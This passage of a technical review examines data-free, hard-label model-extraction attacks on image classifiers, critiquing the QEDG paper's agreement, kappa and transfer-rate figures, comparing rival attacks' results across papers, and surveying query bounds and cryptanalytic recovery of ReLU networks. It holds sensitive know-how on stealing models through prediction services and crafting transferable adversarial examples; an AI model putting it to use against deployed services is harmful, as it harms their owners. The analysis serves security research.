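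The copy's accuracy and its rate of agreement with the target can differ by at most the target's error rate, because wherever the target is right, the copy is right exactly when it agrees with the target. If the target is 99% accurate, the two measures are within one percentage point of each other.

Both measures depend on the choice of test inputs. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish a functionally equivalent copy, which matches the target on every possible input, from one that matches it on inputs typical of the target's task. In data-free attacks, the substitute trains on generated images. It may match almost all of the target's answers on these images and still disagree with the target on photographs. The figures below are for real test images.

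### Agreement beyond chance

Two models that guess at random among ten classes agree 10% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_{k=1}^{K} t_k\, s_k$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if the two models' answers were unrelated. The shares of inputs that the target and the substitute put in class $k$ are $t_k$ and $s_k$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. In the example, all the models answer "cat" for half the pictures, so $p_e$ is 0.5, and kappa is 0.2 for copy A and 0.8 for copy B.

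Pei and colleagues give the correct formula but swap the names of its two quantities, calling $p_o$ the accidental consistency and $p_e$ the relative consistency. They describe how to calculate each one correctly, so the mistake may not have affected their results.

On a balanced test set, kappa adds little beyond making a useless copy easier to recognize. If the target predicts all $K$ classes equally often, $p_e$ is $1/K$ whatever the substitute predicts, so kappa ranks copies exactly as agreement does.

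The QEDG paper reports a "consistency" for every attack without specifying whether this is plain agreement or kappa. The numbers point to kappa. QEDG's copy has 80.24% accuracy on MNIST, and a good MNIST classifier is nearly always right, so agreement should be close to 80.24% as well. With 10% chance agreement, kappa would be

$$\frac{0.8024 - 0.1}{0.9} = 0.780$$

and the printed consistency is 78.03%. The same calculation comes within about two points of every other ten-class entry but one.

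The exception is DFTA, a rival attack, whose consistency on MNIST is 65.61% although its accuracy is only 64.42%. If that consistency is a kappa, the copy agrees with the target on 69.0% of the test images, which is possible only if the target misclassifies at least 4.6% of them. That would be a high error rate for a ResNet-34, a fairly deep network, on such an easy task. Calculating kappa from the accuracy gives 60.5%, so the entry may be a misprint for 60.61%.

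QEDG's consistency scores are kappa values, which can be converted back into agreement. On CIFAR-10, a consistency of 39.45% corresponds to an agreement of 45.5%. The copy's accuracy is 43.86%, so it must repeat the target's mistakes on at least 1.6% of the test images. On CIFAR-100, a consistency of 23.60% corresponds to an agreement of 24.4%, about two percentage points above the copy's accuracy.

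### Adversarial examples that transfer

The third measure is how often adversarial examples, crafted from test images using the copy, fool the target. *DaST* (2020), an early data-free attack, defines this success rate as $n/m$, where $m$ is the number of altered images and $n$ is the number that fool the target. In an untargeted attack, any wrong class counts as a success, and *DaST* uses only images that the target originally classifies correctly. A targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong class.

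Pei and colleagues make the images with three standard methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step in the direction that raises the copy's loss. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works like BIM but usually starts from a random point near the original image. All three limit how much any pixel value can change.

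Transfer is the measure most closely related to boundary queries, since an adversarial example works by crossing the boundary near a real image. Oliynyk and colleagues consider it a valid way to compare two models near their boundaries but warn against comparing transfer rates across papers. In twelve papers that reported transfer, the largest permitted change to a pixel ranged from 0.01 to 0.9. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 is enough to turn any image a uniform grey, and an attacker doesn't need a copy of the classifier to fool it that way.

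The target's own robustness matters just as much. Yuan and colleagues attacked their robust CIFAR-10 classifier with a pixel limit of 8/255. PGD images crafted on the copy from DFHL-RS fooled the target 24.59% of the time, but even images crafted with the target's own gradients succeeded only 31.25% of the time. The copy thus achieved 79% of the success rate possible with full access to the target. A transfer rate is much easier to interpret alongside the full-access rate, which the QEDG paper's tables of transfer rates don't include.

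### DFTA's use of disputed samples

*Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposed the attack that Pei and colleagues call DFTA. Its generator is nearly the same as the one in *IDEAL*, which also has Jie Zhang as first author, but DFTA randomly softens the pseudo-labels to make the images within a class more varied.

Disputed samples come in when the substitute trains. Its loss has three parts:

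$$\mathcal{L}_S = \mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

With hard labels, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}}$ is the cross-entropy between the copy's prediction and the target's label. The second part adds this loss again for every disputed sample. The third adds it again for images whose adversarial examples get the same class from both models. Zhang and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the two models' boundaries are already close there.

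DFTA already gave disputed samples extra weight, doubling their loss where QEDG multiplies it by five. The larger change in QEDG is that the generator is also meant to produce such samples, whereas DFTA emphasizes the ones that happen to turn up.

Zhang and colleagues measured what each part contributes to the transfer rate.

| Version of DFTA | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.13% | 99.26% | 94.36% |
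| Without the extra weight for disputed samples | 73.69% | 96.02% | 91.58% |
| Without the adversarial part | 74.06% | 97.34% | 90.12% |
| Without the class-balance loss | 72.45% | 93.78% | 90.16% |

Disputed samples add about three points to the transfer rate on each dataset, and class balance adds four to five. The test can't show whether accuracy would change in the same way, because copies with similar transfer rates can differ widely in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, DFTA's copy had 61.9% accuracy and fooled the target 98.0% of the time, while a copy made by DFME with a far larger budget fooled it 97.8% of the time but had only 43.9% accuracy.

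### QEDG's accuracy and agreement

In the main experiments of Pei and colleagues, the target is a ResNet-34 and the substitute is a ResNet-18, a shallower network of the same family. They used MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes). For comparison, they ran five other attacks, including DFHL-RS, which is labelled HEE in their tables. The table below compares QEDG with whichever of these attacks had the highest accuracy.

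| Dataset | QEDG | Queries | Best other attack | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80.24% | 5,000 | 64.42% (DFTA) | 20,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.95% | 5,000 | 46.95% (DFTA) | 20,000 |
| SVHN | 66.58% | 30,000 | 60.71% (IDEAL) | 50,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.86% | 30,000 | 39.45% (DFTA) | 50,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.32% | 200,000 | 20.17% (DFME) | 2 million |

QEDG has the highest accuracy and consistency on all five datasets, and it uses the fewest queries on each. The other methods' larger number of queries would give them an advantage if everything else were equal.

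QEDG's lead is 15.8 points on MNIST, 4.4 on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100. MNIST is the easiest of these tasks, but Pei and colleagues also chose QEDG's loss weights on it, and a method usually does best where its designers tuned it. They don't say whether they tuned the rival attacks for the smaller budgets. The table also has only one figure per attack and no measure of variation between runs, so the 2.2-point lead is weak evidence by itself.

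In absolute terms, the copies are poor. The CIFAR-10 copy misclassifies more than half of the test images, and the CIFAR-100 copy more than three quarters. The MNIST copy's accuracy of 80.24% is also low, since the simplest target in the IDEAL paper, a small fully connected network, reached 98.25%. With query budgets of this size, QEDG's copies may still help to craft adversarial examples but could not replace the target as a classifier.

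Pei and colleagues also attacked an MNIST classifier they trained through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. QEDG needed about 20,000 queries to reach the accuracy that DFTA reached with 100,000.

### QEDG's transfer rates

For each dataset, Pei and colleagues tested targeted and untargeted attacks with FGSM, BIM and PGD, which makes 30 comparisons in all. QEDG has the highest rate in 23. It leads in all 20 comparisons with BIM and PGD but in only three of the ten with FGSM. Some examples, including four in which it doesn't lead:

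| Test | QEDG | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted PGD | 50.21% | 47.35% (DFHL-RS) |
| Fashion-MNIST, untargeted FGSM | 80.86% | 83.40% (DFTA) |
| SVHN, untargeted FGSM | 73.90% | 78.93% (IDEAL) |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted PGD | 78.64% | 78.16% (DFTA) |
| CIFAR-10, targeted FGSM | 15.46% | 21.87% (DFHL-RS) |
| CIFAR-10, targeted PGD | 31.33% | 30.83% (IDEAL) |
| CIFAR-100, untargeted FGSM | 91.94% | 92.20% (DFTA) |

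Pei and colleagues write that QEDG has the highest rates on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST regardless of the attack method, but this is wrong for FGSM on Fashion-MNIST. They conclude that QEDG's copy has the boundary most similar to the target's. Many of QEDG's leads are too small to support this conclusion. On CIFAR-10, for example, it beats the next best attack by half a point with both untargeted BIM and untargeted PGD.

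The rates also depend little on how good the copies are. On MNIST, DFHL-RS's copy had 43.31% accuracy and QEDG's had 80.24%, yet BIM images crafted on them fooled the target 45.00% and 45.50% of the time. DaST's copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier had only 11.92% accuracy and 2.18% consistency, but PGD images crafted on it still fooled the target 47.24% of the time. On CIFAR-100, all six attacks had untargeted PGD rates between 88% and 93%.

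The likely reason is the size of the changes. Pei and colleagues allowed up to 0.3 per pixel on the two greyscale datasets and 32/255, or about 0.13, on the colour ones. The colour limit is four times what Zhang and colleagues used for DFTA. Changes this large may fool a classifier without being aimed at its boundary. A control with random changes of the same size would show how much of the success depends on the copy, but the tables don't include one. Targeted attacks are less affected by this problem because random changes rarely produce a particular wrong class. On CIFAR-10, they do show a difference between DaST's copy (10.56% with PGD) and QEDG's (31.33%).

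### The same attacks in other papers

Several rival attacks score far higher in the papers that introduced them than in the QEDG paper. The table shows accuracy, with the number of queries in brackets.

| Attack and dataset | Its own paper | QEDG paper |
|---|---|---|
| IDEAL, MNIST | 96.32% (25,000) | 58.82% (20,000) |
| IDEAL, CIFAR-10 | 68.82% (250,000) | 33.88% (50,000) |
| IDEAL, CIFAR-100 | 36.96% (2 million) | 18.21% (400,000) |
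| DFTA, CIFAR-10 | 61.9% (60,000) | 39.45% (50,000) |
| DFHL-RS, CIFAR-10 | 77.86% (38.4 million) | 34.82% (1 million) |
| DFHL-RS, CIFAR-100 | 51.94% (76.8 million) | 15.87% (2 million) |

The gap for DFHL-RS is the easiest to understand, because Pei and colleagues gave the attack about a fortieth of its usual budget, 1 million queries instead of 38.4 million. Yuan and colleagues found that halving the budget lowered the result by up to four points. The cut to 1 million is about five halvings, which would account for roughly 20 of the 43 points on CIFAR-10 if each had the same effect, though later halvings may have a larger one. The targets also differed, since Yuan and colleagues designed the attack for robust classifiers.

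For IDEAL, the query budget can explain part of the gap on CIFAR-10. In a separate test with 200,000 queries instead of 250,000, Zhang and colleagues reported 63.77%, five points less than in their main experiment, so a cut to 50,000 could well lower the result much more. The budget can't explain the gap on MNIST, where the two budgets are nearly the same and the results differ by 37.5 points. The target's architecture may account for some of that gap, since the 96.32% is for LeNet, a small early image classifier, while Pei and colleagues copied a ResNet-34. But IDEAL also reached 96.51% when the target was AlexNet and 88.41% when it was the fully connected network, so changing the target in that paper moved the result by about eight points at most.

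Uncounted queries are another possible cause. IDEAL's published code leaves altered images out of its query count, and *CaBaGe* reports that IDEAL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at most 25.5% without them. The 33.88% in the QEDG paper is higher than that. If Pei and colleagues counted every query, their figure may be fairer to QEDG than the one in IDEAL's own paper, but they don't describe how they counted. The code also alters MNIST images in fewer ways than CIFAR images, so this explanation is weaker for MNIST, where the gap is hardest to explain.

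DFTA is the most important case because it is QEDG's closest rival on CIFAR-10. Both papers used hard labels, a ResNet-34 target, a ResNet-18 substitute and similar budgets, yet their results differ by 22 points. DFTA's budget is uncertain. The text gives 60,000 queries for the 61.9% result, but the introduction gives the budget as 3.75% of DFME's, which would be 150,000 if DFME used the 4 million queries shown in the accompanying plot. The count may also be incomplete, because Zhang and colleagues state that each round uses 256 queries, or one batch, but the adversarial part of the loss requires sending more images to the target.

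Transfer rates show a similar discrepancy for DFTA on MNIST. The DFTA paper reports that BIM images fooled the target 95.90% of the time with 20,000 queries and a pixel limit of about 0.13. The QEDG paper reports a rate of 33.97% with the same number of queries and a limit of 0.3, although the higher limit should make the attack easier. Zhang and colleagues copied a small convolutional network and Pei and colleagues copied a ResNet-34, so the difference in targets may explain some of the gap. The DFTA paper also reports almost the same three MNIST rates for 10,000 queries, so either the attack had stopped improving by then or one of the budgets is wrong.

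DFME has a different problem, since it needs soft labels to estimate gradients. The QEDG paper reports that it reached 12.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 250,000 queries. For the same budget, the IDEAL paper reports 51.28% with soft labels and 37.91% in its main comparison, where the target apparently returned hard labels. The type of label could therefore explain about 13 of the 39 points between the highest and lowest figures, but not the other 26. The way DFME was adapted to hard labels probably matters too. The IDEAL paper used the framework of DaST, while the QEDG paper doesn't describe its version. Chance may also play a part, because the DFTA paper found DFME extremely unstable on small budgets.

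On CIFAR-100, by contrast, the two papers report similar results for DFME and DaST. With 2 million queries, DFME's accuracy is 20.17% in the QEDG paper and 20.01% in the IDEAL paper, while DaST's is 17.26% and 17.92%. The lower scores in the QEDG paper are therefore specific to certain attacks and datasets, and don't come from a general difference in how it measures accuracy. Some of the reruns may have gone badly, or the query counts may have differed.

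The papers' Azure results are also inconsistent. IDEAL's copy reached over 98% accuracy after 10,000 queries. DFTA's reached 89.11% after 9,200, but its target was a tutorial model with 91.80% accuracy. A copy trained on that model's answers would be unlikely to beat it by six points, so the two attacks probably targeted different models, even though both papers say they followed the setup in DaST. Pei and colleagues trained their own target through a different Azure product, so their result can't show which attack is best.

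These discrepancies make QEDG's lead over DFTA uncertain. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 4.4 points higher than DFTA's in the same paper, but 18 points lower than the figure DFTA's own paper gives for twice as many queries. QEDG is more accurate and needs fewer queries if the lower DFTA figure is right, but it may have no advantage if the higher one is. Settling this would require running both attacks on the same target and counting every image sent to it. Pei and colleagues published QEDG in the AAAI conference proceedings in April 2025, and there appears to be no independent reproduction so far.

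## Whether boundary queries save budget in theory

The experiments leave it unclear how much QEDG gains from querying near the boundary. For simpler classifiers, learning theorists can work out how many labels a learner needs when it can choose its inputs and when it can't. For a single threshold on a line, querying near the boundary saves about 99% of the labels. For an arbitrary boundary among raw images, it also saves a large share, but the learner still needs an impossibly large number of labels.

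### A threshold on a line

Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the target returns "cat" below some threshold and "dog" above it. An attacker who wants to know the threshold to within 0.001 can start by querying 0.5. If the answer is "cat", the threshold lies higher, so the next query is 0.75. Each label halves the remaining interval, so ten labels shrink it by a factor of 1,024, to just under 0.001.

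An attacker who draws the numbers at random needs on the order of 1,000 labels for the same precision. After 100 random queries, the gap between the highest "cat" and the lowest "dog" is about 0.02 wide on average, so the next random number has about a 2% chance of falling inside it. The attacker can already predict the label of any number outside the gap.

Bisection is the ideal form of querying near the substitute's boundary. The attacker's best guess for the threshold is the middle of the remaining interval, so the attacker sends the next query there. Both answers are equally likely, so each label provides one bit of information, the maximum for two classes. Finding one of 1,000 possible positions therefore takes ten labels, and no other method can guarantee the same precision with fewer.

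The same counting gives a minimum for any classifier. If the target could be any of $M$ different classifiers with $K$ classes, an attacker who wants to be sure which one it is needs at least

$$\frac{\log_2 M}{\log_2 K}$$

hard labels. Reaching this minimum requires queries that split the remaining candidates into equal groups, and such queries don't always exist.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier with two classes has a flat boundary. If the boundary passes through the origin, it consists of the inputs $x$ for which $w \cdot x = 0$, where $w$ is a list of $d$ weights. In two dimensions this boundary is a line, and an attacker can find its angle by bisection, as in the threshold problem.

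An attacker can find points on the decision boundary by binary search between inputs of different classes, as in ZSDB3KD and CUTPURSE. If the boundary is a hyperplane through the origin in $d$ dimensions, $d-1$ linearly independent points determine it. Finding each point to precision $\varepsilon$ takes $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ labels, so the total is about $(d-1)\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. For CIFAR-10 images, where $d$ is 3,072, this is about 31,000 labels at a precision of 0.001.

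*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) compares this kind of search with learning from random inputs, which requires a number of labels that grows roughly as $d/\varepsilon$. In the same example, that would be about three million labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper also cites an algorithm that needed about $2d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels in experiments.

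Their main observation connects these results to model stealing through query synthesis, a branch of active learning in which the learner makes up its own inputs and asks for their labels. This can be awkward with human labellers, because invented inputs may make no sense to them, but a prediction service labels whatever it receives. An attacker can therefore run any query-synthesis algorithm against the service, with the same number of queries and the same probability of success.

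In experiments by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 900 queries were enough to copy most linear classifiers, which would cost $0.09 at Amazon's listed price of $0.0001 per query. When the service changed some labels at random, the cost rose to $3.65, or 36,500 queries. If a service returns probabilities, the attacker doesn't need to search for the boundary. For a logistic regression with $d$ features, the attacker can find the weights from $d+1$ answers by solving a system of linear equations.

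They also attacked kernel support vector machines, whose boundaries can curve. In each round, the attacker generates random points and computes the substitute's score for each. A score of zero means the point lies on the substitute's boundary. The attacker sends only the point whose score is closest to zero, then retrains the substitute. QEDG uses the same idea but adds a generator. The kernel attack improved on earlier results by a factor of 5 to 224. The earlier attack also queried near the boundary, but its line search used a query at every step. The improvement therefore supports using the substitute to find the boundary, but doesn't measure the advantage of boundary queries over random ones.

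### When the boundary can be anywhere

Bisection works because the attacker knows that the label changes only once. If the target instead returns "dog" everywhere except in a pocket 0.001 wide, where it returns "cat", each query that returns "dog" rules out only about a thousandth of the pocket's possible positions. An attacker who must be certain of finding the pocket therefore needs about 1,000 queries. Until a query lands inside it, the attacker knows of no boundary to search near. After that, 20 more labels are enough to locate both ends to within a thousandth of the pocket's width.

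Higher dimensions make the search much more expensive, even if the attacker already knows one point on the boundary. Take a cube with sides of length 1 and divide it into cells with sides of length $e$. The cube contains $e^{-d}$ cells. A boundary that crosses the cube without many folds passes through about $e^{-(d-1)}$ of them. An attacker who follows the boundary from cell to cell can ignore the rest, although finding each new cell may take several labels. At a resolution of $e = 0.01$, the counts are:

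| Dimensions | Cells in the whole cube | Cells on the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | $10^{20}$ | $10^{18}$ |
| 3,072 | $10^{6144}$ | $10^{6142}$ |

Following the boundary reduces the count by a factor of $1/e$, here 100, whatever the dimension. This makes a slow attack practical in two dimensions, but it makes no practical difference for raw CIFAR-10 images, because both counts are far beyond any query budget. Even at a coarse resolution of 0.1, the boundary would pass through about $10^{3071}$ cells.

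Castro and Nowak (2008), in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, proved results of this form. A minimax rate describes how fast the error of the best possible method falls when it faces the worst boundary of a given type. Their rates depend on a smoothness $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ the boundary may have sharp bends but no unlimited slopes, and at higher values its slope must change more gradually. In two or more dimensions, if the labels are reliable even close to the boundary, the error after $n$ labels shrinks at these rates:

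$$\text{chosen inputs: } n^{-\alpha/(d-1)}, \qquad \text{random inputs: } n^{-\alpha/(d-1+\alpha)}$$

To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, the learner therefore needs about $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)/\alpha}$ chosen inputs or $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)/\alpha-1}$ random ones. At $\alpha = 1$ these are the two cell counts. Greater smoothness lowers both numbers, but their ratio remains $1/\varepsilon$. Choosing inputs helps less if labels become less reliable closer to the boundary, where the most useful queries lie.

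These rates apply to the worst boundary of each type, and real classifiers are far from the worst case. With 30,000 labels, QEDG trains a CIFAR-10 substitute that is well above chance, whereas an attacker who had to query every cell would learn practically nothing from that many. A network's parameters are shared across inputs, so training on the label for one image also changes the substitute's predictions for many others. If the target and the substitute generalize in similar ways, many of these changes will be correct. Large savings have to come from this kind of structure in the type of model or the data.

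Some types of model are highly structured. A linear classifier has only $d$ weights, so a few thousand boundary points determine the rest of the boundary. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give another example, decision trees over binary features, which an existing algorithm learns with a number of queries polynomial in the number of features, the number of nodes and $1/\varepsilon$.

Structure in the data could also reduce the number of queries needed. Photographs differ in far fewer ways than their pixel values allow. If the relevant images lay close to a five-dimensional surface, the cell counts would depend on five dimensions instead of 3,072. At a resolution of 0.1, the attacker would need about 10,000 points to cover the boundary, compared with 100,000 to cover the whole surface. But a data-free attacker doesn't know where that surface lies, and QEDG's images are probably not on it because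 they look nothing like photographs.

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) also questions the link between active learning and model stealing. Some extraction papers report copying complex models with one or two thousand queries, whereas active learning researchers report smaller savings in comparable settings. The paper attributes most of the reported success to data the attackers already had. If so, the extraction results are weak evidence for what query selection can do in a data-free attack.

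### QEDG's theorem

Pei and colleagues give a theorem on the number of queries an attacker needs when some labels are wrong, either because the service makes errors or because a defence alters its answers. A label counts as wrong here if it differs from the output of the function the attacker wants to copy, regardless of the image's true class.

The theorem starts with an active-learning algorithm that needs $q$ correct labels. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm produces a copy that differs from the target on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. Let $\phi$ be the highest probability of a wrong label for any input, and assume that it is below one half. The attacker can then reach the same error with probability at least $1-2\delta$, using

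$$Q = \frac{8}{(1-2\phi)^2}\; q \,\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

queries. The proof has three steps:

1. The attacker sends each of the $q$ inputs $R$ times and keeps the most common answer.
2. A Chernoff bound, which limits how far a count of independent random events is likely to stray from its average, shows that the majority is wrong with probability at most $e^{-\frac{R}{2}(1/2-\phi)^2}$.
3. The chance that at least one of the $q$ majorities is wrong is at most $q$ times this value, by a rule called the union bound. The attacker chooses $R$ so that the product equals $\delta$. Adding the algorithm's own chance of failure gives $2\delta$.

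If $q = 10{,}000$, $\delta = 0.05$ and the label is wrong one time in ten, the logarithm is 12.2 and the fraction is 12.5. The attacker then has to send each input about 153 times, for a total of 1.53 million queries.

Far fewer repeats would be enough. With 19 repeats, the majority is wrong only if at least ten labels are wrong, which has a probability of about 0.0000039. Over 10,000 inputs, the probability that any majority is wrong is therefore at most 0.039, which is below 0.05. The bound is also loose when errors are very rare. As $\phi$ approaches zero, the formula still gives about 98 repeats, although a single query is enough when the labels are always right.

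The proof also assumes that errors are independent across repeated queries. Many classifiers always return the same answer to the same input, so taking a majority vote over repeated queries cannot correct a wrong answer. A defence that picks a random answer once and stores it for repeated inputs has the same effect.

The number of repeats also rises steeply as the label error rate approaches 50%. At an error rate of 45%, the formula gives almost 9,800 repeats per input. This matters for boundary queries because a defence may mainly alter the answers for inputs near the boundary.

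Pei and colleagues attribute the repeats partly to data augmentation, but QEDG queries each generated image only once and never queries its altered images. If QEDG followed the formula with $\delta = 0.05$ and almost no label errors, its 30,000 queries on CIFAR-10 would cover only about 415 different images.

A more basic limitation is that the theorem takes $q$ as given. Neither the harmony loss nor the diversity loss appears in the formula, and the proof doesn't require inputs near a boundary. The same argument would apply to randomly drawn inputs, with the larger $q$ they require. If $q$ grows exponentially with the dimension, so does $Q$. The theorem therefore gives how many more queries are needed when labels are unreliable, but it can't show that QEDG's queries reduce the number of labels the attack needs.

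It also assumes that the attacker's type of model can represent the target exactly. QEDG's main experiments may not meet this assumption, because the substitute was a shallower network than the target.

### Recovering a network from the bends in its boundary

Cryptographers have studied a type of network whose structure makes exact copying possible from hard labels. Its neurons use the ReLU function, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so each neuron is either on or off for a given input. Within a region of inputs where no neuron switches, the network's class scores are linear functions of the input, and the boundary between two classes is flat. Where the boundary crosses into another region, a neuron switches and the boundary usually bends.

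An attacker who follows the decision boundary can detect bends in it from labels alone. Each bend gives information about one neuron's weights, and enough bends from the same neuron determine those weights up to scale and sign. The attacker works through the network layer by layer, using the recovered layers to interpret bends caused by deeper ones. The attacker doesn't need to cover the whole boundary, because a limited number of neurons causes all its bends.

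The attacks rely on strong assumptions: the attacker knows the number of layers and neurons and can send any real numbers as input, and the network is fully connected and computes with high precision. An ordinary image file allows only 256 values per colour channel, which would make it much harder to locate a bend precisely.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, claim the first attack that can in theory recover an equivalent network from hard labels. It applies only to networks with a single output, which distinguish two classes. For $n$ neurons, $k$ hidden layers, $d_0$ input values and a precision of $\epsilon$, they estimate the cost as

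$$\text{queries: } O\!\left(d_0\, 2^n \log_2 \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right), \qquad \text{computation: } O\!\left(n\, 2^{\,n^2+n+k}\right)$$

With four neurons, $2^n$ is only 16, but with 100 neurons it is about $10^{30}$.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, say the networks in those tests had at most four neurons in two hidden layers. They also call the earlier attack's query count polynomial, which conflicts with Chen and colleagues' estimate. They claim that their own attack's query count and computing time both grow only polynomially.

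Carlini and colleagues report extracting all 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 network with 832 neurons in four hidden layers. They say the attack can fail if a neuron doesn't affect the shape of the boundary, but they expect this to be unlikely in normally trained networks.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute the claim that extraction is polynomial for deep networks. A neuron produces a bend only where it switches, and some neurons are on for almost every input. If a neuron is off for one random input in a billion, the attacker may need about a billion random inputs to find one for which it is off. The attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, since it contributes nothing to the output, but leaving out one that is always on causes errors in the rest of the copy because that neuron affects every later layer.

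The experiments used 20-layer networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with 256 neurons in each hidden layer. The switching rate of the neurons that switched least often fell exponentially with depth. In a sample of a million bends, the number caused by each neuron was roughly proportional to how often it switched. These results come from experiments with random Gaussian inputs, so an attacker who chose inputs differently might find some of the missing bends sooner. But if a neuron never switches, no number of queries will produce a bend for it.

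Ito and colleagues also propose a remedy that estimates the effect of such a neuron from bends caused by the next layer. The resulting copy may not have the target's exact parameters, but it gives the same output as long as the neurons that seemed always on or always off stay that way.

A separate difficulty is finding each neuron's sign, which determines the side of the bend where the neuron is active. The method of Carlini and colleagues moves along the boundary in both directions and compares how soon a neuron in a later layer switches. In their tests on trained networks, this step used the network's internal values, which a real attacker wouldn't have, so the extraction of nearly a million parameters doesn't demonstrate a complete attack from labels alone. They later published a complete attack, but only for a small artificial network whose weights they had constructed to make the signs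 easier to recover.

In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (September 2026), Ito, Miura and Todo reported what they believe is the first complete attack on trained deep networks of this type. Their method finds the signs by comparing the boundary's direction on either side of bends the attacker has already located, so it needs no further queries. In a test that supplied all other information without errors, it found 506 of 510 signs from 50 bends per neuron, while the older method found 337 from the same bends.

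The complete attack worked on four much smaller networks, two trained on MNIST and two on Fashion-MNIST. Each had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. Ito and colleagues recovered every neuron except those that were active for at most 1% of random inputs.

| Target | Queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four hidden layers | 5.3 billion | 98.48% |
| MNIST, six hidden layers | 106 billion | 99.95% |
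| Fashion-MNIST, four hidden layers | 5.3 billion | 100.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST, six hidden layers | 106 billion | 99.74% |

They measured agreement on 100,000 inputs of random noise, not on pictures of digits or clothing. Neurons that are almost always off for noise may be on more often for real images, so leaving them out could matter more for those images. The attack recovered every neuron in the two networks with four hidden layers, so the 1.5% disagreement on one of them probably comes from numerical errors.

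The attack used a very large number of queries for networks of this size. The smaller networks have 13,546 parameters, and determining them to 20 bits each requires at least 82,000 labels from a ten-class classifier. The attack used about 5.3 billion, roughly 65,000 times as many. At the Amazon price that Chandrasekaran and colleagues list, 5.3 billion queries would cost about $530,000, and 106 billion would cost more than $10 million.

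The attack uses nearly all its queries to locate the bends, at about 265,000 per bend. After finding them, it recovered the MNIST network with four hidden layers in about two minutes of computation. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a faster way to process the bends, which speeds up the extraction by several orders of magnitude, and also applies it to a version of the convolutional network LeNet-5. This method replaces the step that sorts bends by neuron, so it saves computing time but does little to reduce the number of queries needed to find the bends.

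## Realistic images as an alternative to boundary queries

Most classifiers have to work on photographs, so an attacker could query photographs or similar images instead of looking for the decision boundary. Researchers usually measure accuracy and agreement on real test images, so errors in regions without real images affect neither. QEDG probably makes many queries in such regions, since Pei and colleagues concede that its images carry no semantic information.

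Suppose each input is a number from 0 to 10, and all photographs lie between 0 and 5. The target switches from "cat" to "dog" at 4 and back to "cat" at 8. An attacker who finds the switch at 8 learns something true about the target, but it doesn't help the copy classify photographs. Labels for ambiguous images may also be harder to learn from. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, argue that a target often gives wrong or ambiguous answers for images altered to make it uncertain, and that the copy generalizes poorly as a result.

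An attacker who wants adversarial examples does need to know the shape of the boundary. To push a photograph at 3.9 just across it, the attacker has to know that the switch is at 4 and not at 4.3. But adversarial examples start from real images, so knowing about the switch at 8 doesn't help here either. The need for adversarial examples is therefore a good reason to query near the boundary around realistic images, but a weaker reason to use QEDG's queries.

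Realistic images may be unavailable, as with rare medical conditions. They also aren't strictly necessary. DB-DFMS, the attack trained only on class balance, made an accurate copy using images that look nothing like photographs, although it used 20 million queries and soft labels. It remains unclear how many queries realistic images save.

### A prior from unrelated pictures

DFMS-HL makes its images more realistic without looking for the boundary. Sanyal and colleagues give the attacker a set of proxy pictures, which may have nothing to do with the target's task. A second network, the discriminator $D$, learns to estimate the probability that an image is a proxy picture and not the generator's work. The generator $G$ turns noise $z$ into images and trains on

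$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\ln\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}}$ is the class-balance loss and $\lambda$ its weight. The first term is -0.11 when the discriminator gives an image a 10% chance of being a proxy picture and -2.30 when it gives a 90% chance. The generator therefore learns to imitate the edges, textures and colours of the proxy pictures. Sanyal and colleagues call this constraint an image prior.

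The proxy pictures can be photographs or computer drawings. Sanyal and colleagues made the drawings by placing triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles of random size on plain backgrounds. They took the photographs from 40 CIFAR-100 classes that don't occur in CIFAR-10, or from ten of those 40. The table shows the accuracy of the copies on CIFAR-10 with hard labels and about 8 million queries.

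| Target | Target's accuracy | Drawn shapes | Photographs, 10 classes | Photographs, 40 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 95.59% | 84.51% | 85.53% | 92.06% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.83% | 85.92% | 83.37% | 90.51% |
| AlexNet | 82.52% | 65.70% | 71.36% | 76.02% |

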